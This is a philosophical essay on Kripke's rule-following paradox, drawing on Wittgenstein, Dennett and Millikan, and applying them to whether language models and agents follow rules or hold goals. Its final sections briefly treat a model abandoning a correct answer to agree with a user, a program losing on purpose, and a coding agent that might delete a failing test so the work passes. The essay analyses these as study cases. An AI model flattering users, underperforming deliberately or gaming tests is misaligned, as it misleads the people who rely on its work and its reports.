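| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Suppose Ann has never added a number as large as 57. Everyone has some such limit, since nobody has added infinitely many numbers. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her she should have answered 5 if she wants to use "+" as she always has, because until now she has meant quus by it.

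Ann's past answers cannot refute this. Plus and quus agree on all 57 × 57 = 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, so even if she has worked through every pair, her answers fit both. Practice with larger numbers would rule out this version of quus, but not one that first differs from addition at a million.

The sceptic lets Ann recall everything she has ever done and inspect every fact about her own mind. If she still can't find anything that makes it true that she meant plus, he concludes that no such fact exists. Most readers therefore take the problem to be about what facts exist, not about what Ann can know. Kripke agrees that the sceptic's suggestion is crazy but not logically impossible, so he thinks some fact ought to show that it is false.

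Ann might say that she learned a general method. To add two numbers, she puts two heaps of marbles together and counts the result. The sceptic asks how she knows that by "count" she meant counting and not "quounting", which gives 5 whenever one of the heaps contains 57 marbles or more. The sceptic can ask the same question about any rule for applying the first rule. A mental picture or a special feeling of meaning plus doesn't settle the question either, because she could have the same picture or feeling while meaning quus.

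Kripke argues that the greater simplicity of plus does not answer the sceptic. Simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic wants to know what fact these hypotheses are about. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it would not persuade someone who thinks there is nothing to be right about beyond the best short description of Ann's behaviour.

### Can dispositions settle it?

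The most natural answer is that Ann *would have said* 125 if someone had asked her earlier, whereas a person who meant quus would have said 5. Wittgenstein accepts a similar claim from the teacher, who says she already knew that the pupil should write 1002. He takes her to mean roughly that she would have given this number if asked, and compares her remark to "If he had fallen into the water, I should have jumped in after him". This kind of answer also suits researchers who study machines, since they can often run a system on the disputed case.

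The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three objections Kripke raised to this answer. One is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that Ann would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it agrees with plus on every pair of numbers Ann could handle and gives 5 for all other pairs.

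The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that this is no problem for ordinary dispositions. We call a glass fragile even though it could never survive the journey to a distant star where someone might drop it. Fodor similarly pointed out that scientists use the ideal gas laws without knowing what would happen to a real gas under ideal conditions. So perhaps Ann is disposed to give sums, other things being equal, even for numbers that she will never reach. Kripke answers that nobody knows what Ann would do with a brain big enough to hold such numbers, and that she might go mad. If we stipulate that she would still act on what she had meant all along, we assume a fact about what she meant, which the disposition was supposed to provide.

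His second objection is that people have dispositions to make mistakes. Suppose Ann forgets to carry when she is tired. To work out 68 + 57, she adds 8 and 7 to get 15, writes down the 5, adds 6 and 5 to get 11, and answers 115. If by "+" she means whatever function matches her dispositions, then she means one that sometimes drops a ten, so her answer is correct, and nobody ever adds wrongly. A defender of this view will want to set aside the cases in which she makes a mistake, but he needs to know which function she means before he can identify them.

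Kripke makes a related point about machines. A calculator's parts may seem to embody addition, but they don't settle which rule it follows, because gears wear down and wires melt. Wittgenstein noticed that we tend to forget that parts can fail when we treat a machine as a symbol of its own future movements, though we remember it when we have to predict what a particular machine will do. Kripke argues that whether a worn gear counts as a malfunction depends on what the designer intended the machine to do, which we can't determine from its physical structure alone. For a pocket calculator, we can check the manual. A neural network is harder to judge because no engineer wrote down what its weights should compute for each input. The developers' aims provide a standard for calling an output faulty, but that standard comes from the developers, not from the network itself.

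The third objection is that dispositions concern what Ann *will* say, while meaning concerns what she *should* say. Even if we know for certain that she will answer 125, it does not follow that 125 is right. Philosophers disagree about how much this objection adds. Daniel Whiting argues that meanings place obligations on speakers. Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss reply that "blue" can be true of some things and false of others without anyone being obliged to do anything. Even if they are right, somebody who identifies meaning with dispositions must still explain how a speaker can be wrong, so the objection about mistakes is probably the most serious.

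### Kripke's sceptical solution

Kripke fails to find the fact, but he thinks it would be insane to conclude that nobody means anything. He instead offers what he calls a sceptical solution, modelled on David Hume's treatment of causation. It accepts that the fact is missing and argues that ordinary talk about meaning never depended on it. In terms the philosopher George Wilson later introduced, Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts the *basic* sceptical conclusion, that no fact about a speaker of the kind sought constitutes her meaning something, but rejects the *radical* one, that no one ever means anything.

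Kripke's solution, as Verheggen explains it in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, replaces truth conditions with assertibility conditions. He asks when other people may say that Ann means plus, rather than what would make it true. They may say it when her answers agree with the ones they would give often enough, and when her mistakes aren't too bizarre for them to make sense of. If a child keeps answering 5 and the teacher's corrections never work, people stop treating the child as someone who adds. The practice is useful because people depend on one another's sums, as when a customer relies on a grocer to calculate her change the way she would.

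On Kripke's view, if we consider Ann entirely by herself, we can say only that she does whatever she is inclined to do. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, can still count as a rule-follower, but Kripke says that when we call him one, we take him into our community and apply our tests to him. Kripke could apparently say the same about a machine, since the tests concern answers and he does not mention what the candidate is made of.

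### What else might fix the rule

John McDowell thought that Kripke overlooked the passage immediately after the paradox, where Wittgenstein blames the paradox on a misunderstanding and says there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation. The sceptic wins only if Ann has to interpret the plus sign before she can use it, because he can then supply a second interpretation that fits just as well. McDowell denies that she interprets anything. Her teachers brought her up in the custom of adding, which fixes the rule, and someone brought up in that custom simply sees that 68 + 57 requires the answer 125. McDowell does not think anyone can describe the custom purely as noises and movements without losing what makes some of them correct, so his answer does not give an outsider a test to run.

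Crispin Wright looked instead to intentions. People usually know what they intend without inferring it from what they have done, and intentions cover cases that nobody has thought about. If Ann intended to add, her intention is the fact the sceptic wanted, and he is wrong to demand that she work it out from neutral evidence. Wright admits that this kind of knowledge is puzzling, because an intention has to fit what a person does in new situations, much as a disposition does, yet the person can usually report it without effort.

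Paul Boghossian accepts that an appeal to intention can answer Kripke's specific challenge, but he doubts that it explains rule-following in general. To apply an intention to add, Ann has to recognise that it covers 68 + 57 and draw the appropriate conclusion. Drawing a conclusion is itself a way of following a rule. If that required a further intention, applying the further intention would require another, and so on without end. At some level, then, people must follow rules without consulting any intention. In his 1989 survey of the debate, Boghossian replied to the sceptic that meaning plus may be a fact in its own right, not reducible to facts of another kind. Kripke had called this option desperate. It is at least consistent, but it gives an observer little guidance about which systems mean plus.

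Philip Pettit's account is the most useful for examining a machine. A learner who sees a few examples becomes inclined to extend them in a particular way, so for that learner they illustrate one rule and not the countless others that fit. This resembles the appeal to dispositions, but Pettit also accounts for mistakes. When the learner's answers conflict with one another, or with other people's, the learner takes this as a sign that something has interfered. For example, someone who judges a jacket black in a shop and blue in the street may blame the shop's yellow lamps. The rule is the one that the inclination picks out when nothing interferes, and people find out what counts as interference by trying to resolve such conflicts. The inclination might still lead to the sceptic's answer in some case that nobody has tried. Pettit can then say that the learner was following the sceptic's rule.

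### How regular the behaviour has to be

All of these answers assume that the behaviour has a pattern, and several passages in the *Investigations* discuss how regular that pattern must be. Wittgenstein does not require it to be perfect. A pupil copying out numbers may make occasional mistakes in the order, or a systematic one, such as writing 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, and Wittgenstein finds no sharp line between the two kinds of mistake. The pupil has learned the series once he succeeds often, rather than once in a hundred attempts, and nobody can say exactly how far he must continue it.

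In section 82 Wittgenstein asks what we mean by "the rule by which he proceeds" when we watch someone use words. We might mean the hypothesis that best describes his use, the rule he looks up, or the rule he gives us when we ask, and these can differ. Wittgenstein then supposes that observation reveals no clear rule and that asking the speaker does not help, because he defines a name for us but is prepared to change the definition. The phrase may then mean nothing in his case. Wittgenstein next imagines people in a field who start one ball game after another, finish few of them, and throw the ball about aimlessly in between. An observer who said they were following definite rules at every throw would be wrong.

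To count as language, speech must also connect regularly with action. In section 207, Wittgenstein imagines people who carry on ordinary human activities and seem to talk as they do. Gagging one of them throws their actions into confusion, so the sounds have some effect. But an explorer who tries to learn the language finds no regular connection between the sounds and what the people do. Wittgenstein concludes that there is not enough regularity to call the sounds a language.

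Section 237 describes a man who uses a line as his rule. He moves one point of a pair of compasses along it and draws with the other, opening and closing the compasses as he goes. He watches the line carefully, as if it determined everything he did. Nobody else can find any regularity in the way the opening changes or learn to do the same. He may feel that the line is guiding him, but Wittgenstein says it is not a rule. Some very complicated formula no doubt fits the curve he drew, but he has no way of going on that someone else could pick up.

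One performance is not enough either. According to sections 198 and 199, a person goes by a signpost only where there is a custom of using signposts, and there could not have been just one occasion on which just one person obeyed a rule. This requirement concerns the setting as well as how often something has to happen. Wittgenstein imagines two people from a tribe without games who sit at a board and make the moves of a chess game. Most of us would say they were playing chess. He then imagines them yelling and stamping their feet instead, in a way that some code translates into the same moves, and asks what right we would have to call it a game.

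In section 202 he adds that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it. He later illustrates this with a man who writes "S" in a diary on every day that he has a certain sensation. Only the man's own impression determines whether today's sensation is the same one, so calling an entry "right" means only that it seems right to him. Wittgenstein compares checking one such memory against another to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its report is true.

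Section 242 widens the requirement from one person to the people who communicate with him. They must agree in definitions and also, for the most part, in judgements. If two people with the same definition of a metre kept getting wildly different lengths for the same table, there would be no such thing as measuring it. People agree in how they measure, but they don't decide the table's length by vote, and the result can surprise all of them.

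### One person or a community?

Readers disagree about whether, in these passages, following a rule requires other people. Kripke thought it does, and section 202 seems to support him, since Wittgenstein writes there that nobody can obey a rule "privately". The philosophers Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker replied that "privately" there does not mean "alone". On their reading, a custom has to be regular and open to view, but one person might have a custom that nobody else shares. In section 243 Wittgenstein imagines people who speak only in monologue, talking to themselves as they work. An explorer might translate their speech and even predict their actions, because he hears them making resolutions. Wittgenstein rules out a language that no one else *could* understand.

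Adding more people does not obviously help with Kripke's problem. Wright (1984) concluded that a community can support a thin notion of correct usage, but that it does no better than a solitary speaker at giving words meanings that settle the right answer in advance, whatever anyone goes on to say. In Boghossian's example, everyone in a village might be disposed to call a certain horsy-looking cow a horse on a dark night. They would all be wrong, so what the word means cannot simply be what the community is disposed to say. A community's dispositions are finite and fallible, just as one person's are, so it is hard to see why they should fix a rule if one person's do not.

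A community supplies a check on Ann's answers that she may lack alone, one that does not depend on how they seem to her. She could also get such a check by counting marbles, or by comparing today's answer with one she wrote down last year. The need for an independent check therefore looks better supported than the need for a community, though most real checks, including counting marbles, rely on techniques that somebody had to teach her.

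### Do language models only conform to patterns?

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies these arguments to language models and concludes that the models do not follow rules. He argues that a machine can produce sequences that match arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means belonging to a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. In his view, when a person talks to a model, only the person enforces standards of correctness and bears responsibility, and the model's output counts for something only when a person takes it up.

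Fenoglio says better models could not overcome this, because his criterion concerns a system's position rather than its abilities. To make a commitment, in a sense he takes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, one must belong to a practice whose members assess one another. Others can challenge and sanction a member, who bears the consequences when they withdraw their trust. No behavioural evidence can satisfy this criterion, as Fenoglio intends. He leaves open whether future institutions might give an artificial system such a position.

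Fenoglio's argument relies on Kripke's claim that no fact about an isolated system determines what counts as a correct continuation. But that claim applies to Ann too. If she follows rules because other people test and correct her answers, Fenoglio must explain why testing and correcting a model's answers doesn't make it follow rules as well. He answers that the practice must be reciprocal and that a model bears no consequences. This may be a good account of responsibility, but it is much less clear that it comes from Wittgenstein's passages on rules, where the pupil only has to react to teaching and go on as others do. When Wittgenstein asks when an explorer should say that strangers are giving and obeying orders, he points to their behaviour and its setting. Someone could accept everything Wittgenstein says about signposts, compasses and series and still reject Fenoglio's conclusion.

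In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan warned against casually applying words such as "knows" and "believes" to a system that predicts the next token. Some readers took him to mean that such a system is only a predictor and could never deserve those words. In a later paper, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, he says that he does not hold this view. His project, which he places in the spirit of the later Wittgenstein, concerns how people use and misuse words, and he does not claim to have uncovered the system's true nature. People learned to apply "believes" to one another in a world they share, and Shanahan wants them to notice how much of that background is missing when they apply it to a chatbot. The word may become more appropriate for a later system if more of the background is in place. Fenoglio cites Shanahan for the view that such attributions reflect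 linguistic habit rather than warranted inference, which is closer to the reading that Shanahan has rejected.

*Analysing the case for ChatGPT's Intentionality* also starts from Wittgenstein but arrives at behavioural criteria. It holds that we can correctly say someone has a belief or a desire when they act in the ways that govern our use of those words. One requirement is coherence over time. If a person acts against a belief they have professed, we expect an explanation, perhaps that they changed their mind or never really held it. GPT-4, the system the paper examined, lacked this coherence. A version customised to play a conscious AI spoke of its biggest desire and, a few questions later, described its desires as a way of connecting with the user. The paper treats this as a limitation of the technology, and partly as an effect of restrictions imposed by the developers. It therefore allows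 that a later system could meet the criteria, whereas Fenoglio holds that no amount of coherent behaviour would be enough.

In the conversation with GPT-4, the rule the model gave when asked did not describe what it went on to do. The rule it "looked up" was presumably the custom instructions, which described its behaviour only for a while. Anyone who says that a chatbot follows a rule should therefore say which of the three things Wittgenstein distinguished in section 82 they mean: a pattern that researchers have found, a written instruction in the prompt, or the model's own statement.

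The gagged speakers of section 207 are relevant to the many models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If a researcher deletes the reasoning and the answers get worse, the words were affecting the answers, but the sounds made by Wittgenstein's tribe also affected what its members did. To show that the words mean what they appear to mean, the researcher also has to find a regular connection between what the model writes and what it then does. A coding agent offers many more chances to look for this connection than a system that only chats, because the agent may write that it will run the tests before changing a file, and anyone can check whether it does.

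### Training by correction

In section 208, Wittgenstein describes teaching by examples and practice. The teacher shows the pupil how to continue a pattern, the pupil copies, and the teacher influences him by "expressions of agreement, rejection, expectation, encouragement". This sounds much like the later stage of a language model's training, which rewards the replies that raters prefer. The teacher gives the pupil only examples and corrections, so the fact that a model gets only these is no objection to saying that it follows a rule.

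It also does not seem to matter that we cannot say when the model started to follow the rule. Wittgenstein imagines people trained to read aloud, as if they were reading machines. At first a learner sometimes makes roughly the right sound by accident, and eventually the teacher says that he can read. Wittgenstein thinks it makes no sense to ask which word was the first he really read. A researcher who watches a network's accuracy rise during training is in much the same position as this teacher.

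Still, training by itself explains only how the reaction came about. Wittgenstein considers the answer that he goes by a signpost because someone trained him to react to it. He says this gives only a causal connection, and he also appeals to the custom of using signposts. Arithmetic and English grammar are customs too, and the model learned from a record of them. Its outputs can therefore be right or wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on how anything seems to the model. But the same is true of a parrot's sums, so being right or wrong by our standard isn't enough to count as following the rule. The model also has to use that standard.

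Training also does not rule out the sceptic's alternative rules, because the raters score a finite number of replies and many rules give the same result on all of them. The pupil had likewise continued the series correctly up to 1000 before writing 1004.

*The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) discusses two agents that develop their own signals, without any human custom behind them, while working on a shared task. The signals are opaque to people, but the paper argues that they still meet Wittgenstein's demand for a public criterion of correctness, since each agent has a partner and miscommunication brings a negative reward. The paper is right that this is not a private language in Wittgenstein's sense, because a human code-breaker could in principle work out what the signals do. It is more doubtful that the reward is a criterion of correctness. The reward makes some signals more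 frequent, but just as water isn't mistaken when it fails to follow a slope, a signal isn't incorrect merely because the reward makes it less frequent.

### Correcting one's own mistakes

Wittgenstein asks how an observer who does not know the rules of a game can tell a player's mistakes from correct play. He answers that players show characteristic signs of having made a mistake. For example, we can recognise that someone is correcting a slip of the tongue without knowing their language. This is a promising test for AI systems because it depends on whether the system itself treats some of its outputs as wrong.

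Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, looked for something of this kind in very simple agents. They trained pairs of agents from scratch, without human text, on a ten-step cooperative task. Each agent could see only its own state but needed to know its partner's, and the two could communicate using only seven tokens. The environment also echoed each agent's messages back to it. The agents developed a circuit that detects a mismatch between an agent's intended message and the echo.

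Wu and Xiao ran controls to test whether the agents had simply learned to use an input that the experimenters gave them. In one, they replaced the echo with the same agent's token from a different episode, which kept the statistics of the signal but broke its connection with what the agent had just sent. In another, they delivered both agents' tokens in random order without labels, so that nothing marked an agent's own message. They also measured how much an agent's message after a mismatch helped its partner. These checks matter because an agent that reacts to any odd input is not correcting itself. Wu and Xiao call the result behavioural self-monitoring, and they suspend judgement on whether AI systems could have subjective experience. Whether such agents follow a rule or merely accord with one is a separate question.

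The circuit compares what an agent sent with what came back, so it can detect a garbled message but not one that the agent sent accurately but should not have sent. Pettit's learner has to detect both kinds of error.

Language models now do things that look much more like this. A model working through a calculation may remark that a step is wrong and redo it, and a coding agent that sees a test fail will usually go back and change its code. Such text could be only an imitation of people correcting themselves, since the training data must contain many examples. An experimenter can test this by planting errors. If the model flags altered steps and leaves sound ones alone, in problems unlike any it has seen, its remarks are tracking the errors. If it writes "wait, that's wrong" about equally often after altered and sound steps, the remark is like the apparent care of the man with the compasses,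 which is not evidence of following a rule.

A coding agent that runs its program checks its work against something outside itself, but a model that rereads its own answer and pronounces it correct may be like the person who buys a second copy of the newspaper to check the first. Repetition can still catch slips, as when people do a sum twice. Suppose a model slips on 10 per cent of its attempts at a sum, and that the slips are independent. If it tries three times and takes the majority answer, the chance that at least two attempts go wrong is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or about 3 per cent. But if it has learned quus instead of addition, even its attempts without slips will all give 5 for 68 + 57, so taking the majority answer won't correct the error.

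Another test is for a user to tell the model that its correct answer of 125 is wrong. If the model checks and stands by the answer, that is some evidence that it treats arithmetic as the standard. If it apologises and offers whatever number the user seems to prefer, it has changed its answer without correcting a mistake, and "agree with the user" describes its behaviour better than "add".

A model that passed all of these tests would meet the conditions in the *Investigations* about as well as many human pupils do, unless we add a requirement like Fenoglio's about bearing consequences. The tests would still not show that it was following the rule its trainers intended. If the pupil who wrote 1004 had checked his work, he would have found nothing wrong, and if he had carelessly written 1002, he would have crossed it out.

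## Where the two accounts agree and where they differ

A pupil told to keep adding 2 does so up to 1000 and then adds 4 each time. Anyone who notices the pattern can easily predict his answers, but his teacher still says that 1004 is wrong. Dennett's account explains why the prediction succeeds, and Wittgenstein's explains what the teacher is objecting to. For Dennett, regularity justifies an attribution by supporting prediction, whereas Wittgenstein treats it as a background without which there would be no point in calling answers correct or incorrect.

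Section 142 of the *Philosophical Investigations* illustrates this background with a shopkeeper who prices cheese by putting a lump on the scales. Weighing the cheese would be pointless if lumps often grew or shrank for no obvious reason, but the stability of cheese doesn't set the price. Similarly, people could not have a practice of adding unless their answers were fairly regular, but the fact that most people answer 125 to 68 + 57 doesn't make that answer right.

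| Question | Dennett | Wittgenstein |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be regular? | The system's behaviour, seen as what a rational agent would do | A custom, including training, correction and links between words and actions |
| How much irregularity is allowed? | Any amount, if the pattern still improves prediction | No fixed limit, but exceptions cannot be as common as the rule |
| What makes an act a mistake? | It departs from the best interpretation, or from the system's function | It is wrong by the standard of a practice, and people correct such acts |
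| What settles the matter? | How well the attribution predicts, which any observer can check | The practice, which an observer can learn to recognise |
| Can a solitary system qualify? | Yes | Readers disagree |

If a mouse turns towards the cheese in 55 of every 100 trials, Dennett can count this as a real but weak tendency, given enough trials. Wittgenstein's standard makes it harder to call the other 45 turns mistakes, because he thought our ordinary ways of talking would lose their point if rule and exception became about equally common. But he was writing about a whole practice, while Dennett looks for the pattern in the behaviour of the system itself. Within a practice, one pupil can get half his sums wrong and still be learning to add, since the people around him mostly get theirs right.

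Dennett's test also assumes that the system is rational. Datteri (2026) points out in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* that this is separate from assuming that it has beliefs and desires. Someone might think that a robotic vacuum cleaner wants to recharge and knows where its dock is, but not expect it to go there, because they think robots can act irrationally. An observer can't predict what the robot will do from its beliefs and desires without some assumption about how it acts on them. Dennett declined to define rationality, so two observers who agree about a system's desires may still predict different behaviour. The Wittgensteinian approach needs a similar assumption. According to *Analysing the case for ChatGPT's Intentionality*, the ordinary criteria for attributing an intention to someone assume that they pursue their goals in light of their beliefs.

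The accounts differ more clearly over mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. An interpretationist can deny that her rule is "add without carrying", even though it predicts all of her answers, by looking at what else she does. If Smith wants the total and has a faulty method, she should be surprised to count 38 marbles and look for her error. If she is performing some other operation, the count won't bother her. Wittgenstein would be interested in the same reaction because it shows her holding her answer to a standard. He also allows that correcting a pupil may fail, and that the teacher might then accept the pupil's way of going on and teach the usual way as a variant of it.

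Dennett's account applies to solitary systems, because one system's behaviour can contain a pattern whether or not there are others like it. In *Man as the Measure*, a review of Kripke's book, Pears asks whether Robinson Crusoe's use of words might slip during his years alone without his noticing. An interpretationist can describe the slip as a change in which interpretation best predicts Crusoe's behaviour, and needn't call either usage wrong. Those who think that rules require other people disagree about what those people must contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts the communitarian view, that a speaker must mean what some community means, with Verheggen's view that a speaker must have used words to communicate with somebody. Verheggen also requires the speakers to interact with a world they share, so chatting with users would not automatically be enough for a language model.

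Dennett and Wittgenstein both deny that a hidden inner item settles what a person means or wants. Wittgenstein describes B, who watches A write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and suddenly says that he can go on. B may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or only felt that the series is easy. None of these events is the understanding itself, since someone could think of the formula without understanding the series. The circumstances in which B thinks of it justify him in saying that he can go on. Dennett similarly holds that a shopping list in the head has no more meaning of its own than one on paper, because the meaning of either depends on its role in a larger scheme of purposes. A researcher who found a component of a neural network that seemed to encode a goal would therefore still need to find out what the network did with it.

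### Dennett's coin machine

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) explains mistakes using a soft-drink machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state he calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Certain metal slugs also put it into Q, and we then say it has made a mistake. But physics explains both responses equally well, and one could describe the machine as a flawless detector of quarters-or-slugs. It counts as a fallible quarter detector only because its designers, owners and users want it to detect quarters.

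Now suppose someone installs the machine in Panama. Vending machines cannot distinguish American quarters from the quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck both from the same stock. If the local Pepsi franchise chose the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, the machine is right to accept them and makes a mistake when it accepts an American quarter, even though nothing inside it has changed. If it reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa means nothing, but it gains the function of detecting them once someone recognises that it is useful and uses it for that purpose.

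Dennett gives the machine a counter, which has recorded more than 1.4 million coins over ten years in the United States. If the Panamanian owners chose the machine to detect quarter-balboas, it identifies the first one correctly, even if they forgot to reset the counter. So a long record of behaviour doesn't settle what counts as a mistake, because machines with different functions could have the same record.

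Dennett accepts all of this for both vending machines and people, while many philosophers would accept it for a vending machine but deny it for people. He imagines a tribe whose word "glug" refers to the explosive gas in their marshes, which so far has always been methane. If they also call acetylene "glug", nothing in their past behaviour or present dispositions may determine whether they have made a mistake. Dennett thinks there is then no further fact to discover, while his opponents believe there is one, even if nobody can find it.

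### Does a function supply the missing "should"?

Kripke objected that dispositions concern only what Ann will say, while meaning concerns what she should say. A function seems to provide this missing standard. The coin machine is disposed to accept slugs, but it shouldn't, because that is not what it is for. Kripke took a similar view of machines but would not apply it to Ann, who seems to know directly that she means plus. Dennett replies that natural selection, which has no intentions, designed people too, and that their meanings depend on functions just as a machine's do.

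Millikan (1990) develops this reply in detail in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*. A male hoverfly catches a passing female by turning to intercept her. The size of his turn depends on where her image falls on his retina and how fast it is moving. For example, if the image is 60 degrees off centre and moving at 100 degrees per second, he turns through 130 degrees. Suppose no male has ever met a female whose image moved at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Then a rule of doing nothing at those speeds, and following the usual rule at all others, fits every successful chase in history.

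Millikan says that the hoverfly still has the biological purpose of following the usual rule, because his ancestors caught females by making the turns it requires, and the exception for certain speeds did nothing to help them. She then supposes that normal hoverflies have a blind spot for those speeds and never respond to them. Their dispositions would then match the rule with the exception, but their purpose would still be to follow the usual rule, which is the gap Kripke describes between what someone will do and what they should do.

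People have to learn arithmetic, but Millikan thinks learning can also create purposes. A rat that falls ill after eating soap will avoid the taste of soap and so acquires the purpose of avoiding it, even if no rat has eaten soap before and an infection caused the illness. On her view, Ann means plus if she has the purpose of adding, and this purpose ultimately depends on the history of the mechanisms that let people learn.

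One objection is that Ann's evolutionary history seems the wrong sort of thing to guide her. *The Argument from Normativity against Dispositional Analyses of Meaning* proposes that something can determine the correct use of a sentence only if it can motivate the speaker's use. Ann's history doesn't give her a reason to write 125, and she may know nothing about it. Millikan can answer that any instruction Ann consults would itself need interpreting, so her most basic purposes cannot be instructions. This seems a good answer to the demand for conscious guidance, but it leaves Ann with much less authority over what she means than she thought she had.

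It can also be unclear what something's function is. If a frog snaps at a lead pellet, its eye may have wrongly signalled a fly, or it may have correctly signalled a dark moving spot and the mistake occurred in some later process. Dennett accepts that sometimes there is no fact about which description is right. Millikan gets a more definite answer for the hoverfly, but she assumes that the rule with the exception is more complicated than the rule without it, and Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes it more complicated.

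Some functions also depend on what people want. Borgo, Garbacz and Vermaas (2010) distinguish two versions of the design stance, one of which requires treating the designer as an agent with beliefs and desires. If the Panamanian machine has its function because the franchise holder chose it for a purpose, we explain the machine's mistakes by his intentions, and Kripke can ask what determines those intentions. Explaining functions by natural selection avoids this circularity. The function reply therefore explains how a disposition can be wrong, which is a large part of what Kripke wanted. It does less to explain how Ann could know which answer is right, or to show that a definite function always exists.

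The reply matters for AI systems because training resembles selection. Training keeps a mechanism because of what it achieved, so there is something the mechanism can fail to do. This makes a reward different from a slope that water runs down.

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that an artefact could acquire functions of its own by learning. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the learning period, when the function is still forming, and the later period, when errors become possible. Language models have roughly such a line, at the point when their developers stop adjusting the weights. But Dennett adds that a function can change afterwards if the environment does, and users constantly find new uses for language models.

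### Four cases

Dennett grants a thermostat a minimal goal. On the psychologist John Anderson's rational analysis, as Datteri describes it, a thermostat can have the goal of keeping the temperature within a range without desiring to do so. Bennett is stricter in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepting talk of beliefs and desires only where it unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common, which excludes thermostats. Thermostats also fail Wittgenstein's conditions for following a rule. If a thermostat's sensor drifts and it holds the room at 17 degrees with the dial at 20, its owner will call this wrong, but nothing the thermostat does counts as treating 17 as a mistake. These verdicts are compatible because having a minimal goal differs from following a rule.

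Suppose a calculator has a worn part that makes it drop the 1 it should carry from the units to the tens, so it answers 115 to 68 + 57. It gets about 45 per cent of two-digit sums wrong, because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits add up to 10 or more. "It adds without the first carry" predicts every answer, so prediction alone gives us no reason to call 115 a mistake. Both accounts take the standard for a mistake from outside the calculator. For Dennett, the standard is the calculator's job, so he can call 115 a mistake because people made the calculator for adding. If a teacher then kept it to show pupils what happens when they forget to carry, 115 would be the answer it was supposed to give. For Wittgenstein, the standard is the practice of arithmetic, so 115 would still be the wrong answer to the sum, whatever anyone used the calculator for.

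A chess program that loses on purpose raises a different problem, since every move it makes is legal. Suppose a company builds one to let children win. We can predict its moves well if we assume it wants to lose, but badly if we assume it wants checkmate. Assuming it wants to lose also distinguishes it from a weak program. When a child leaves her queen undefended, a weak program will usually take it, but this one will find a plausible way to leave it alone. It has to recognise good moves to avoid them. Dennett can therefore say that its goal is to lose, and that it makes a mistake if it accidentally gives checkmate.

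On Wittgenstein's account, losing on purpose also depends on a custom of playing to win. Without that custom, the program would only be bringing about positions in which its king cannot escape. He could also ask whether the program throws the game or the company does. If the program undid an accidental advantage, for example by giving back a piece it was forced to capture, that would be a sign of correction, though perhaps only a faint one if the company had programmed that response too.

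Suppose a language model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests. Dennett would need to know how it treats harmless requests, since a model that refused nearly everything could get the same result. If it readily answers harmless requests, "it wants to avoid helping people do harm" predicts its behaviour well, and the five failures may be noise. But if the five requests it answered were the only ones that asked for the information as part of a story, "it refuses unless the request is for fiction" predicts all 100 responses. An observer who wants to predict the model's next response should then prefer that description, even though the simpler one still captures a real pattern.

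For Wittgenstein, 95 refusals are regular enough for us to ask whether the model is following a rule, but counting them doesn't show whether the other five responses were mistakes. They are mistakes by the standard of the developer's policy. To show that the model follows this policy, and doesn't merely accord with it most of the time, an experimenter would need evidence that the model itself treats such responses as wrong. For example, it might begin a harmful story and stop partway without prompting from the user, while finishing harmless ones. Millikan's reasoning judges the responses by the model's function, which may differ from the policy. If raters rewarded harmful stories during training, the model did what training had selected it to do, and the fault lay in the training.

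### Can something have a goal without following a rule?

Refusing harmful requests involves a policy, but many goals don't. A mouse can search for food without having any standard for searching correctly. If it finds no food, it has failed to reach its goal, but that doesn't mean it treats its own search as wrong.

Kripke's problem arises for goals as well as for words, so something has to fix which outcomes would satisfy the mouse. The pattern in its behaviour, or the function of its food-seeking mechanisms, might be enough to do this. The problem therefore doesn't show that the mouse has to use a standard, or that goals need norms.

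Millikan gives a further reason to think that goals come before explicit rules. Like Boghossian, she argues that an agent cannot follow every rule by representing it and then applying it. So some purposes must guide behaviour without the agent representing them, and those purposes cannot all depend on explicit rule-following.

A newly hatched cuckoo shows how simple such a purpose can be. It tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest, surely without knowing that this removes its competitors for food. Dennett thinks the purpose can belong to the chick, and not just to natural selection, to a greater or lesser degree. Even fairly undemanding accounts of meaning require more than the chick has. The philosopher Hannah Ginsborg, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, says that a person who means something by a word must take her own use of it to be appropriate, although she need not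 have any rule in mind. The chick can push without taking its pushing to be appropriate, so Wittgenstein's conditions look too strong for goals this simple.

They apply more naturally to intentions, and to outcomes that exist only because of rules. Checkmate depends on the rules of chess, but a program can pursue it while people supply those rules. Saying that a system is trying to obey a rule is a stronger claim, because it implies that the system uses the rule as a standard. An observer can justify saying that a coding agent has the goal of making the tests pass by showing that this predicts what it does. Saying that the agent is trying to write correct code also requires evidence that it would reject a program that passed every test but was still wrong.

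## How many goals fit the same behaviour

Suppose a coding agent always responds to a failing test by repairing the code, although it could delete the test. It might want correct code, a passing test, or the approval of whoever reviews its work. It might even want to delete the test but be very bad at choosing actions that achieve what it wants. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, which means that the same evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses. Computer scientists have worked out how far behaviour underdetermines goals and what further information reduces the number of possible goals.

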